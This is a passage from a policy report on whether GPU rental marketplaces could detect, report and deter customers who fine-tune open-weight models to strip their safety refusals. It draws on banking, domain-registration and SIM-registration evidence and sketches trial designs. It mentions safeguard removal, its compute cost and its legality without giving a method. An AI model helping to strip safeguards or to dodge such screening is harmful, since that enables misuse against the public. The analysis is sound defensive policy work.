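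90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

More than 98% of the alerts are false because harmless jobs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Even a small error rate on the harmless jobs produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

Whether this is practical for the platform depends partly on how long each review takes. The next table assumes 20 minutes per alert and keeps the detection rate at 90%.

| Harmless jobs wrongly flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Review time per month |
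|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,085 | 1.8% | 1,695 hours |
| 1% | 1,089 | 8.3% | 363 hours |
| 0.1% | 190 | 47% | 63 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 33 hours |

One full-time reviewer working 140 hours a month could handle 420 alerts. Ninety of those would be correct and the other 330 false, so the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.33% of harmless jobs. A platform with twelve reviewers could handle the original false-positive rate of 5%. At $30 an hour, they would cost about $51,000 a month, or 51 cents per job. That is a lot if the typical job costs a few dollars, but a large company might be able to afford it.

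A bigger difficulty is that 20 minutes of review may not settle anything. A reviewer who has only the readings that triggered the alert can't learn much by looking at them again, and would have to write to the customer before deciding whether to refuse or report them. A one-hour job would be over before the customer answered. Reviewers would also be asking nearly 5,000 honest customers a month to explain themselves.

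Egler and colleagues' detector would do somewhat better on false alarms. At a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 1,055 alerts, of which 56 (5.3%) would be correct. But it needs the training data and both models, which a marketplace doesn't have.

Showing that a detector is accurate enough would take a large test. By a common rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials probably has a true error rate below 3 ÷ *n*. A platform would therefore have to run it on about 900 different harmless jobs without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.33%. Egler and colleagues had five harmless jobs, and Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings covered 42 models and programs in total.

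The platform can also increase the share of alerts that are correct by monitoring only jobs that exceed the memory threshold. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 jobs exceed it and that 20 of those are harmful. The original detector, which wrongly flags 5% of harmless jobs, would then raise 117 alerts, of which 18, or about 15%, would be correct. One person could review them all in 39 hours.

The reviewers would also have more information. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers verify large customers' identities, ask them to declare what they are running, classify the jobs automatically and investigate when the classification is uncertain. A marketplace with a memory threshold would already have each such customer's name and declaration, so a reviewer could look for mismatches, such as a customer who said they would only run a model but appears to be training one. The monitoring would still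 miss the other 80 harmful jobs, which fall below the threshold.

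## Reporting, refusing and tracing customers

If a platform is still suspicious after reviewing an alert, it can question the customer, refuse or suspend them, report them to an authority, preserve their records or warn other platforms. Banks take the same steps, under laws that specify what to report and where to send it, and that protect them from lawsuits for reporting. GPU platforms have almost no such legal support. They also have little to report, because removing a model's safeguards is usually legal. Keeping good records is probably the most useful step, since banks' records have helped investigators build cases even though banks have stopped very little criminal money.

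### Whether there is an offence to report

No general US federal law seems to forbid changing an open-weight model so that it stops refusing. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, but as Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out, someone who alters a model takes on those duties only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb used earlier the threshold for that model is:

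6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ÷ 3 ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The longest removal that Feng and colleagues recorded took about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 90,000 times less. A company that deploys an altered model could still face claims under the EU's revised product liability rules, as Gomes notes, but only after someone is harmed. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they would cover a public uncensored chatbot but not a model that someone alters and keeps private.

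Licences vary more than laws do. Since September 2024, Meta's acceptable use policy for new Llama models has prohibited deliberately removing their safety measures. Many other open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, use the Apache licence, which lets people modify them freely. Breaching a licence is normally a matter between the user and the developer, so a platform that noticed a breach of Meta's policy could tell Meta but would have no crime to report to the police.

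The clearest exception is child sexual abuse material. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI image generator designed to produce such material, with a maximum sentence of five years. "Adapt" would cover someone who fine-tunes an ordinary image model for this purpose, but probably not someone who removes the refusals from a general-purpose language model, even though that model might also write abusive text.

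A renter who removes a model's safeguards in order to commit fraud may be guilty of preparing or conspiring to commit it, but that depends on a plan the platform will rarely see. So in most cases a platform could report only a suspicion that someone might later misuse a legally altered model.

A government could require platforms to file reports without banning safeguard removal. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, recount that in 1970 Congress required American banks to keep customer records and report large cash transactions, but did not make money laundering a federal crime until 1986. The early reports were meant to provide evidence of other crimes, such as tax evasion. A law could similarly require platforms to report a defined event, such as a customer giving a false identity to rent a large machine.

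### Questioning, suspending and refusing

To review an alert properly, a platform needs the customer's identity, their stated purpose and the readings from the machine in one place. Peer-to-peer marketplaces usually don't have all three together. Reviewers also need a written policy on which jobs are unacceptable. The terms described earlier from TensorDock, Fluidstack, GPUhub and Runpod don't mention altering a model's safeguards, so even a reviewer who was certain that a customer was doing this wouldn't know whether to object.

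Asking the customer takes little effort and often clears up an innocent mismatch. But it also warns a guilty customer, who can download the altered model and delete the machine's contents within minutes. The platform should therefore preserve its own records before contacting the customer. Banks have a similar problem, and US law forbids them to tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report about that customer.

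Suspending a customer works only while they still need the machine. It could seriously disrupt someone who spends weeks running a copy of Kimi K3 with its safeguards removed, but it will seldom come in time to stop a one-hour job. The platform also needs a way to stop the machine without erasing it, in case investigators later get a court order for the contents, and a way for the customer to appeal.

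### Where a report would go

American banks send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, and 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search its database. Nobody runs an equivalent reporting system for AI models. A platform could contact the police or the FBI, but an officer who learned that a customer had fine-tuned a model for an hour would have little reason to investigate.

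Reporting could also get an American platform into legal trouble. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. It makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and for customers who have consented. The privacy policies of Runpod and Vast.ai allow disclosure to the authorities, which might count as consent, but a small company would be unwise to rely on this without a lawyer's advice. The law protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file, a protection Congress widened in 2001, and a rental platform would need something similar.

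US law already requires online services, probably including GPU rental platforms, to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, and limits their liability for doing so. The law doesn't require them to search for the material, so a platform that never looks at customers' files will rarely have anything to report.

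A new authority for reports of other AI misuse could be small if it covered only large rentals. In the earlier example, monitoring only the jobs above the memory threshold produced 117 alerts a month. If ten platforms of that size reported every such alert and each took 20 minutes to read, three analysts could read them all. If the platforms instead reported the alerts from all their jobs, the authority would need about 120 analysts.

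### Warning other platforms

US law protects registered financial institutions when they share information with each other about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), more than 7,200 institutions had registered, but only 1.4% of that year's suspicious activity reports, about 65,000, mentioned such sharing.

GPU platforms have no such protection. A platform that told its competitors a named customer was dangerous could face a defamation claim, and in Europe it would also need a legal basis for sharing personal data. A shared blacklist would be worse for honest customers than a single closed account, because one platform's mistake could shut them out of the whole market.

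Another part of the banking system, FinCEN's information requests, would suit rentals better. An investigator who has credible evidence against someone can ask FinCEN to send the name to financial institutions across the country, which then check whether they have dealt with that person. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 of these requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each name. A similar system would let an investigator ask every GPU marketplace at once whether it had rented to a suspect. Platforms would receive names only when there was already evidence, and they wouldn't have to hand over other customers' records. But the system would work only if platforms had verified names to search, because a marketplace that has only its customers' email addresses couldn't give a reliable answer.

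### What bank reporting has achieved

American financial institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, according to Judge and Kashyap, and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which they must file even when nothing looks suspicious. The FinCEN figures below cover how criminal investigators use the two kinds of report, mostly counted together.

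| Use in fiscal year 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tax-agency criminal investigations that began with a report | 11.7% |
| Tax-agency criminal investigations opened whose main subject appeared in a report | 88.6% |
| FBI suspects arrested in cases tied to reports | 5,957 |
| FBI suspects indicted in cases tied to reports | 4,727 |
| FBI suspects convicted in cases tied to reports | 2,795 |

Most of these figures show that a suspect was linked to a report, but not that the report mattered. Someone who deposits $11,000 in cash from selling a car appears in the database. The FBI might also have arrested many of the same people without the database. FinCEN gives a 98% conviction rate for tax-agency cases in which the main subject had a report on file, but no rate for cases in which the main subject had none.

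Investigators are usually said to follow up 4% of suspicious activity reports. This figure comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association of large banks. In 2017 the surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) was still citing this figure in June, in a letter urging FinCEN to reduce low-value reporting.

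The 4% figure is old and comes from an industry that wants fewer obligations. It probably also understates use, since an investigator can read a report in the database without contacting the bank. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies don't usually record whether a report was useful, so better figures are scarce. But an earlier GAO survey of six federal agencies found that more than 72% of personnel had used bank reports in their investigations.

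Critics reply that the reports seldom reveal a crime nobody knew about. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that the tax agency opened about 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025 and that reports started only around 275 of them. The 275 appears to cover suspicious activity reports alone, since about 308 investigations (11.7%) began with a filing of any kind and those reports accounted for 89.3% of them. It also leaves out investigations by other agencies. That is still only about one tax investigation for every 17,000 suspicious activity reports. Anthony concludes that if most of the information helps only after police have noticed a crime, they could get it from the bank with a warrant instead.

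This is a good argument about GPU rentals, whether or not it is right for banks. If most of the value lies in records that investigators consult once they have a suspect, a platform can provide that value without a reporting system, by verifying large customers and keeping the records until a court asks for them.

### How much criminal money the rules stop

Anti-money-laundering rules do badly when judged by how much criminal money they intercept. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to an extract in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. Judge and Kashyap cite two older estimates, 0.2% from the United Nations in 2011 and 1.1% from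 Europol, the EU's police agency, in 2016.

These percentages are very uncertain. Pol acknowledges that the data are poorly validated and that the findings can't be definitive. Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, and the percentages depend heavily on the estimate used. If the total were $1 trillion instead of $3 trillion, the share intercepted would triple, but only to 0.3%.

A more serious problem is that the amount of money intercepted is a poor measure of deterrence. Judge and Kashyap explain that rules that deterred nearly all laundering would leave little money to seize, while useless rules might still produce large seizures because so much money was being laundered. Comparing compliance costs with the money recovered also leaves out the benefit of sending traffickers to prison.

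The evidence on deterrence is also discouraging. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Reuter told Maryland Today, in *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, that the results were "somewhere between disappointing and wretched". But Nazzari and Reuter did find evidence that the system helps the authorities pursue criminal enterprises. According to a summary of their review in *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), reports support cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers by adding details or corroborating other evidence.

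A rental platform's records could likewise be useful in court while stopping hardly anyone. They might be less useful than a bank's, because someone who regularly launders money leaves many transactions, while someone who fine-tunes one small model may leave only one.

### Too many reports and too many closed accounts

Banks risk a large fine if they fail to report a launderer but usually face no penalty for reporting an honest customer, so they file many reports mainly to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive reporting. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, by the American law firm Adams & Reese, describes reports on unusual but lawful activity that left out information investigators needed. The problem could be worse in an industry with no experience of reporting. *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), by the Egmont Group, a global network of financial intelligence agencies, found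 that defensive or poor reports, particularly from businesses outside finance, made it harder for agencies to produce useful intelligence.

The same incentives would affect GPU platforms. Suppose that filing a report takes $25 of staff time, failing to report a harmful job brings a $250,000 fine, and the authorities discover one such failure in twenty. The expected cost of not reporting a harmful job is then $12,500, so reporting is the cheaper choice for any job with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. In the earlier example of monitoring every job, about 1.8% of alerts were correct. The platform would therefore report every alert it couldn't clear, which might be thousands a month. A regulator could prevent this by punishing only deliberate or reckless failures, and by telling platforms which reports it doesn't want. In its letter, the House committee asks FinCEN to tell banks which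 reports it doesn't want.

Fixed thresholds increase the number of reports over time. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies using FinCEN's own portal opened only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. A memory threshold for GPU rentals would likewise cover more rentals as chips gain memory, and a single machine with eight H200s already has almost four times the suggested 300 gigabytes.

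To change banks' incentives, FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to judge their anti-money-laundering programmes more by measurable results and less by whether they follow a set process, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

Banks can also protect themselves by dropping customers who might cause trouble. The Global Anticorruption Blog notes that financial institutions commonly cut ties with entire low-income countries, and gives the example of South Sudan, which struggles to get international finance. Those who lose access may have done nothing suspicious.

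A marketplace would be even quicker to drop customers. A 20-minute review costs $10 at $30 an hour. If the platform keeps a quarter of what a customer spends, the customer has to spend $40 to cover that, so closing the account of someone who has spent $10 is cheaper than investigating. In the earlier example, closing every flagged account would remove about 55 honest jobs for each harmful one.

The platform can afford to investigate large rentals because it would keep almost $200 a day from renting out ten H200s at the earlier price. Limiting small customers to small machines while a question about them is open would be fairer than closing their accounts.

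### What a year of records could add

Suppose police find an uncensored model that someone used in a crime, and they know which model it was made from and when it first appeared online. They suspect that whoever altered it rented a GPU in the two days before it appeared. A platform that runs 100,000 jobs a month would run about 6,700 in two days, and ten such platforms would run about 67,000. Records of which chips customers rented and how much data they uploaded would rule out many of these jobs, but would probably leave far too many to investigate.

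If the model needed more than 300 gigabytes, and 2,000 of each platform's monthly jobs are that size, each platform would have about 130 candidates. Investigators could narrow these down by looking for uploads that matched the model's size, then compare the remaining customers' names and stated purposes with other evidence.

The search is much easier once police have a suspect. They can ask each platform about one name, and a matching rental on the right date could corroborate the rest of the case. To make this possible, the platform needs to keep the verified name, the payment details, the connection addresses, the chips and hours used, the amount of data transferred and any statement of purpose, but not the customer's files. American investigators can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can extend this once for another 90 days, but this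 doesn't help if the platform has already deleted them. Keeping records for a year would be enough for many crimes, but not for one committed with a model that had been circulating for several years.

No publicly known prosecution for misusing AI seems to have depended on identity records from a GPU rental platform. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using an image generator to make abuse images of children. Instagram had reported his account for distributing such images, which led police to him and then to his devices. In October 2024, an English court sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for crimes that included making abuse images with the help of AI software. He had offered his services to an undercover police officer. In both cases, police started with the person distributing the images and did not need to find out where the computing took place.

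These cases are weak evidence of how useful rental records would be in other cases, since most marketplaces don't yet verify renters and image generators often run on home computers. Account records did help Anthropic attribute the distillation campaigns, though those campaigns involved thousands of accounts.

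## Estimating how much misuse screening would deter

No GPU marketplace seems to have introduced screening and measured how much harmful fine-tuning it prevented. A rough estimate comes from multiplying three shares:

share of misuse prevented = share of actors who would rent from a covered platform × chance that screening stops or dissuades them × share who do not switch to another route

An actor here is anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model without its safeguards, and a covered platform is one that screens its renters. The last share is the fraction of people stopped by screening who give up.

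Take first a casual user of small models. If 30% of such people would rent from a covered platform, screening stops half of those, and a fifth of the people stopped then give up, the result is:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3%

For a group that needs a model with a trillion parameters or more, renting is harder to avoid and switching is harder too:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%

All six inputs are illustrative. The 3% also assumes that marketplaces check everybody. Under the memory threshold, the casual user would not be checked, so screening would prevent none of this misuse.

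### How far the inputs can be trusted

The first share has the strongest support. Small models fit on gaming cards and thousands of altered copies are free to download, so 0.3 is probably too high for the casual user. A trillion-parameter model needs several data-centre GPUs even when compressed, but some people could use a university's or an employer's machines, or pay for a hosted service, so the figure there is 0.8 rather than 1.

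The second share is more doubtful. In the earlier example, an identity check caught 18% of people planning a harmful job giving false names, and 80% passed under their real names. For screening to stop half of all the people planning a harmful job, 40% of those using their real names would have to give up when asked for a passport or out of fear of being traced. That is possible for dabblers but optimistic for anyone with a serious plan.

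The third share is mostly guesswork, and the best evidence on it comes from outside AI. The table shows how much the estimate depends on all three shares.

| Group and assumptions | Would rent from a covered platform | Stopped or dissuaded | Do not switch | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user, pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Casual user, worked case | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3% |
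| Casual user, optimistic | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Very large model, pessimistic | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5% |
| Very large model, worked case | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Very large model, optimistic | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50% |

Even if screening stopped every renter, the estimate for the casual case would rise only from 3% to 6%, because most casual users never rent and most of those who do have an easy alternative. The 24% estimate would rise to 48%.

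The inputs also affect one another. If only half the market adopted screening, the first share for the large-model group would fall from 0.8 to about 0.4. The third share would also fall, because a person turned away could go to a platform that doesn't check. If the third share fell to 0.2, screening half the market would prevent 4% of the misuse, a sixth of the original figure.

The formula counts offenders, not harm. Screening is likely to deter the least determined offenders, so a 24% fall in their number probably means a smaller proportional fall in harm.

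### Stopping people and stopping supply

One published copy serves everyone, so for published models the useful figure is the chance that no producer succeeds. With 50 independent producers and a 90% chance of stopping each one, it is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

About five of the 50 would get through on average, and one is enough. Screening would have to stop each one with a probability of 98.6% to have even odds of stopping them all.

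The calculation assumes that each producer's outcome is independent of the others', and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If all 50 rented from one company whose check stopped either all of them or none, there would be a 90% chance that none succeeded. Producers of small models are much closer to the independent case, since many own their hardware. Producers of very large models are fewer and have fewer companies to rent from. With five independent producers, a 90% chance of stopping each gives a 59% chance that no copy appears.

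But 90% is far more than the worked case supports. A producer counts as stopped only if they don't find another route, and the formula gives a 24% chance of that. With two independent producers, the chance that both are stopped falls to about 6%.

Screening could still delay the first copy. If 90% of attempts fail, the first success takes ten attempts on average. With a new attempt every two days, the first copy would appear after about 20 days instead of two. With a 24% failure rate, it would appear in less than three days on average.

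People who download a published copy of one of the largest models still have to find machines to run it, but people who use a hosted service don't. If one operator got past screening and sold access, the share of people who don't switch might drop from 0.6 to 0.1, and the share of misuse prevented from 24% to 4%.

### What happened when domain names became harder to buy

Registering a domain name resembles renting a GPU. Both cost a few dollars and take minutes, nearly all the customers are honest, and many sellers compete for them. Some countries have tightened the rules for registering domains, and researchers have studied how offenders responded.

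For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain cost one yuan (10 to 15 US cents), and spammers bought them in bulk. From 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry required paper documents and validation, and restricted registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign sellers. The lowest reported price rose to about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured the effect of these changes using three collections of spam, a widely used blacklist, and the registration dates of 1,000 randomly chosen domains that spammers had advertised.

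Within days, spammers had almost stopped registering new .cn addresses. They switched to Russian addresses, ending in .ru, and by mid-January were registering as many of these as they had previously registered in China. They kept using old .cn addresses for six weeks, apparently from a stockpile. The total volume of spam domains didn't change. In terms of the formula, screening stopped nearly everyone at the covered supplier, but hardly anyone gave up, so it prevented almost no spam registrations overall.

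The study can't separate the effect of the paperwork from that of the price rise, since both came at once. Part of the drop also came before the announcement, perhaps because some spammers had advance warning. Neither point weakens the finding on displacement. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that Russia would enforce a similar policy from 1 April 2010, and expected the spammers to move again. Some remained months later. According to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*, the security company M86 found that a third of the different domains it saw in spam one August were Russian.

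Liu and colleagues' second case shows how much coverage matters. In September 2010 eNom, a large American seller of domains, agreed to act against illegal online pharmacies. Of 1,223 spam-advertised pharmacy domains registered through eNom, it suspended 825, or 67%, and 151 moved to other sellers. This was a real loss to the owners, but eNom had sold only 9% of the 14,286 pharmacy domains in the sample, so the suspensions removed about 6% of the sample, before counting any replacements.

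### The Danish identity checks

The most encouraging result comes from DIFO, the organisation responsible for Danish addresses. Its *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* reports that an analysis in November 2017 found 3,075 suspected scam shops, 6.73% of the active web shops with a .dk address. After DIFO tightened its identity checks, a repeat of the analysis at the end of March 2018 found 475, or 1.03%, a fall of 85% in about four months.

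DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018) describes a design close to what a GPU marketplace might use. Danish customers had to use NemID, the national electronic identity. DIFO gave foreign customers a risk score based partly on what it had learned from more than 2,000 earlier seizures. Those with no apparent risk got their domain at once. Low-risk customers had 30 days to document their identity, and high-risk customers had to do so before the domain worked. DIFO removed 3,816 domains for lack of documentation. In one of the groups it counted, only four customers had sent documents that it rejected, and the others hadn't replied. The check therefore seems to have worked mainly because customers didn't reply, not because staff spotted forgeries.

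The 85% fall is not a measure of crime prevented, mainly because it covers only .dk addresses, so a shop that reopened under .com would look like a success. Police were also getting court orders to seize domains at the time, so the identity checks may not explain the whole fall. Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain*, a more recent page from the Danish registry, describes a list of 3,578 domains, mostly concerning intellectual property and gambling, of which 7 ended in .dk and 1,009 in .com. The list shows that plenty of abuse happens outside .dk, but not that it moved there, especially since there are more than a hundred times as many .com addresses as .dk ones.

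Some of the Danish scammers may have given up rather than moved to .com. A Danish address helps a shop selling counterfeit shoes to Danes gain trust, so .com is a worse substitute for the shop than .ru was for a spammer who wanted throwaway addresses. Similarly, a person who needs ten fast, connected GPUs would probably find it harder to get a substitute than a person who needs one GPU for an hour.

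### Comparing strict and lax sellers

In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) compared many sellers at one time instead of following one rule change. They identified about 28,000 domains that criminals had registered for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or card details). They used a statistical model to relate the number of these domains to sellers' policies across 1,066 combinations of seller and domain ending.

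| Seller's policy | Associated difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Checking the customer's email or phone details before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Accepting bank transfers | 74% fewer |
| Accepting cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Each dollar of discount | 49% more |
| Letting software open accounts or register domains automatically | 401% more |

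These are associations, and a strict seller may differ from a lax one in other ways. If they are causal, they suggest that modest checks put offenders off a particular seller, which supports a figure of 0.5 or higher for the second share. They are no evidence about the third share, because a phisher who avoids a strict seller and buys from a lax one produces the same pattern as a phisher who gives up.

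Some of the difference may also reflect honest customers staying away. When Nosyk and colleagues compared malicious registrations with legitimate ones, restrictions cut the odds that a given domain was malicious by only about 19%. How quickly sellers took down bad domains was barely related to the amount of phishing, perhaps because even a short-lived site can collect passwords. A GPU platform that closes accounts after a job finishes should expect a similarly weak effect.

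### Compulsory registration of SIM cards

In many countries, people could once buy prepaid SIM cards without showing identification. Most governments now require it, mainly to counter terrorism and help the police. If recording customers' names deterred crime by itself, these requirements should have had a measurable effect.

Mexico made prepaid SIM registration compulsory in 2009 and repealed the rule three years later. The senate's reasons included a 40% rise in daily recorded extortion calls and an 8% rise in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010, according to GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013). Those figures don't show that registration failed, since crime in Mexico was rising anyway and might have risen faster without it. GSMA is the mobile operators' trade association and opposes such mandates because its members bear the cost. It found no empirical evidence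 in 2013 that registration reduced crime, and it repeats the point in its policy handbook entry, *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out an effect, but so many countries have tried registration that a large one should have been easy to find.

Simple crime counts can easily mislead, as they did after the Philippines passed a SIM registration law in October 2022. Inquirer's *Cybercrimes still up despite SIM registration law* (2023) reported 4,104 cybercrimes involving SIM cards in the first half of 2023, up 190% from 1,415 a year earlier. But the mass deactivation of unregistered cards came only after that period, so this was hardly a test of the law. Manila Bulletin's *SIM registration works, PNP records 42.9% reduction in cybercrime after full implementation* (2024) compares police counts of 14,893 cybercrime cases from January to July 2023 and 6,385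 from August to December. The 42.9% is the second count as a share of the first, not the size of the reduction, and the periods differ in length. Cases per month fell by 40%, from about 2,128 to 1,277.

Even if the 40% figure was calculated correctly, changes in reporting, police work or the scams themselves could have caused it. Inquirer's *SIM registration 'not silver bullet' vs text scams* reports that the telecoms regulator admitted text scams had continued.

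A registered name may also belong to someone other than the user. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) reports interviews with people in Kenya and Tanzania, some of whom used SIM cards registered to someone else, such as a parent. Most supported registration and thought it made fraudsters easier to trace. Several worried that it would lead more people to use cards in other people's names, putting both the user and the legal owner at greater risk.

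### Certainty of detection and severity of punishment

Displacement isn't inevitable. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in 26% of their observations, while in 27% crime also fell nearby. Most of these were physical crimes, however, and switching to another website is easier than crossing town to burgle a different house.

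Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much stronger evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime than that harsher punishment does. Lengthening prison sentences that are already long seems to add little deterrence, partly because many offenders discount a distant and uncertain penalty.

In the study closest to customer screening, Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø examined a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database, which added many more people charged with crimes. Adding a person to the database cut their reoffending in the following year by up to 42%. The researchers estimated that a 1% increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by more than 2%. The database made these people easier to identify without imposing any new punishment, and verifying names on rental accounts is also meant to make customers easier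 to identify.

The comparison has a weak point. A burglar may leave DNA at the scene, but an altered model usually carries no trace of the account that rented the GPU. To catch the renter, investigators need to discover the harm, connect it to one rental, find the records still in existence and find the right name on them. With chances of 50%, 10%, 80% and 40%, the overall probability is:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6%

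If verification raises the last figure from 40% to 80%, the total doubles from 1.6% to 3.2%, but few offenders would notice the difference. The chance of connecting the harm to a rental is the lowest of these figures, and an identity check does not directly raise it.

Offenders' beliefs about their chance of being caught matter as much as the true chance. A platform that tells customers it keeps verified records might deter some who don't realise how rarely police could use them. This effect could fade if customers heard that nobody was ever caught. Findings about the certainty of punishment also don't always transfer between settings. In a Hawaiian programme that gave people on probation a short, near-certain jail stay for each violation, 21% were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of a randomly chosen control group. A later trial in four other states found no overall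 reduction in new arrests.

Evidence from cheap online crime is more encouraging than the spam study. Booter services knock websites offline for a few tens of dollars a month, often for young customers with little skill. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas et al., 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Widely reported court cases had no consistent effect. An FBI operation that closed several services at once in December 2018 cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. This suggests that some casual offenders stop, at least for a while, when the easy supplier disappears. It also supports acting against many suppliers at once, since closing a single booter had only a brief effect.

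### Trials that could replace the guesses

The second share is the easiest to measure. The testers suggested earlier could use specimen documents to request machines above the memory threshold. The platform's management would agree to this in advance without telling the staff who handle applications, and nobody would need to alter a real model. Global Voices' *Why do Bart Simpson and Monkey D. Luffy have registered SIM cards* (2023) describes a similar test in which a Philippine government commission registered SIM cards using cartoon characters' pictures and fake identity documents.

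If testers made 200 attempts and the platforms stopped half, the true rate would probably lie between 43% and 57%. Twenty attempts at each of ten platforms would give a decent estimate of the average rate but wouldn't rank the platforms reliably, since one platform's result could be off by 22 percentage points. Testers are also paid to persist, so they can't show how many real offenders would lose interest.

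Staggered adoption could help estimate the third share. Platforms would start screening in a random order, perhaps two every three months, so that some were screening while others weren't. Mexico's new SIM registry, introduced in 2026, happens to have a similar schedule. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico extends cell phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered* reports that, with fewer than half of all lines registered in late June, the regulator set ten deadlines between 15 August and 31 December according to the last digit of the phone number. That digit is unrelated to whether someone is an extortionist, so researchers could compare extortion calls from numbers ending in 0 with those from numbers ending in 9.

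Comparing numbers with earlier and later deadlines would exaggerate the benefit, though, because an extortionist could switch to a number with a later deadline. GPU platforms would have the same problem. Suppose two equal groups of platforms each have 50 harmful rentals a month. One group starts screening and loses 25 of them, of which 20 move to the other group. The platforms that screen now have 25 harmful rentals, 64% fewer than the 70 at the other platforms, but the total has fallen only 5%, from 100 to 95. A trial therefore has to add up the harmful rentals at every platform, including those that refuse to take part, or its estimate of deterrence will include rentals that only moved elsewhere.

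An estimate of deterrence also requires a count of misuse, but platforms rarely learn which fine-tuning jobs were harmful. They could instead count accounts that paid with stolen cards or later drew a complaint from the police. These are imperfect substitutes, because card thieves need many accounts, while someone removing a model's safeguards needs only one.

Counts of new uncensored models would measure supply more directly. A before-and-after count would be almost useless, because the monthly number that 10a Labs recorded nearly quadrupled after the release of a single tool. A better design would compare large models with small ones. A 300-gigabyte threshold should affect models above about 600 billion parameters, whose weights take up more than 300 gigabytes even at four bits each. It should not affect small models.

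Suppose people publish 60 uncensored copies of very large models in the six months before screening and 36 in the six months after, while uncensored copies of small models rise by 10%, from 1,800 to 1,980. Without screening, the number for very large models might also have risen by 10%, to 66, so the estimated effect is a fall of 45%. Researchers should leave out repackaged duplicates and check that the models have stopped refusing. They should also record the number of days between a model's release and its first working uncensored copy. Developers release few very large models each year, so it might take several years to tell a real delay from chance. The count would miss private models, including those trained on someone's own harmful material, which screening has some of its best chances of deterring.

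### What result would count as success

The organisers should set the standard for success before the trial begins, or almost any outcome could look good afterwards. For a scheme with a memory threshold, a sensible standard might require platforms to stop at least nine in ten testers who use specimen documents. It would also require new uncensored copies of very large models either to fall by a fifth compared with those of small models or to arrive at least two weeks later. A fall at participating platforms matched by an equal rise elsewhere should count as failure. For small models, even complete success would prevent about 3% of misuse, which is too little for any realistic trial to detect.

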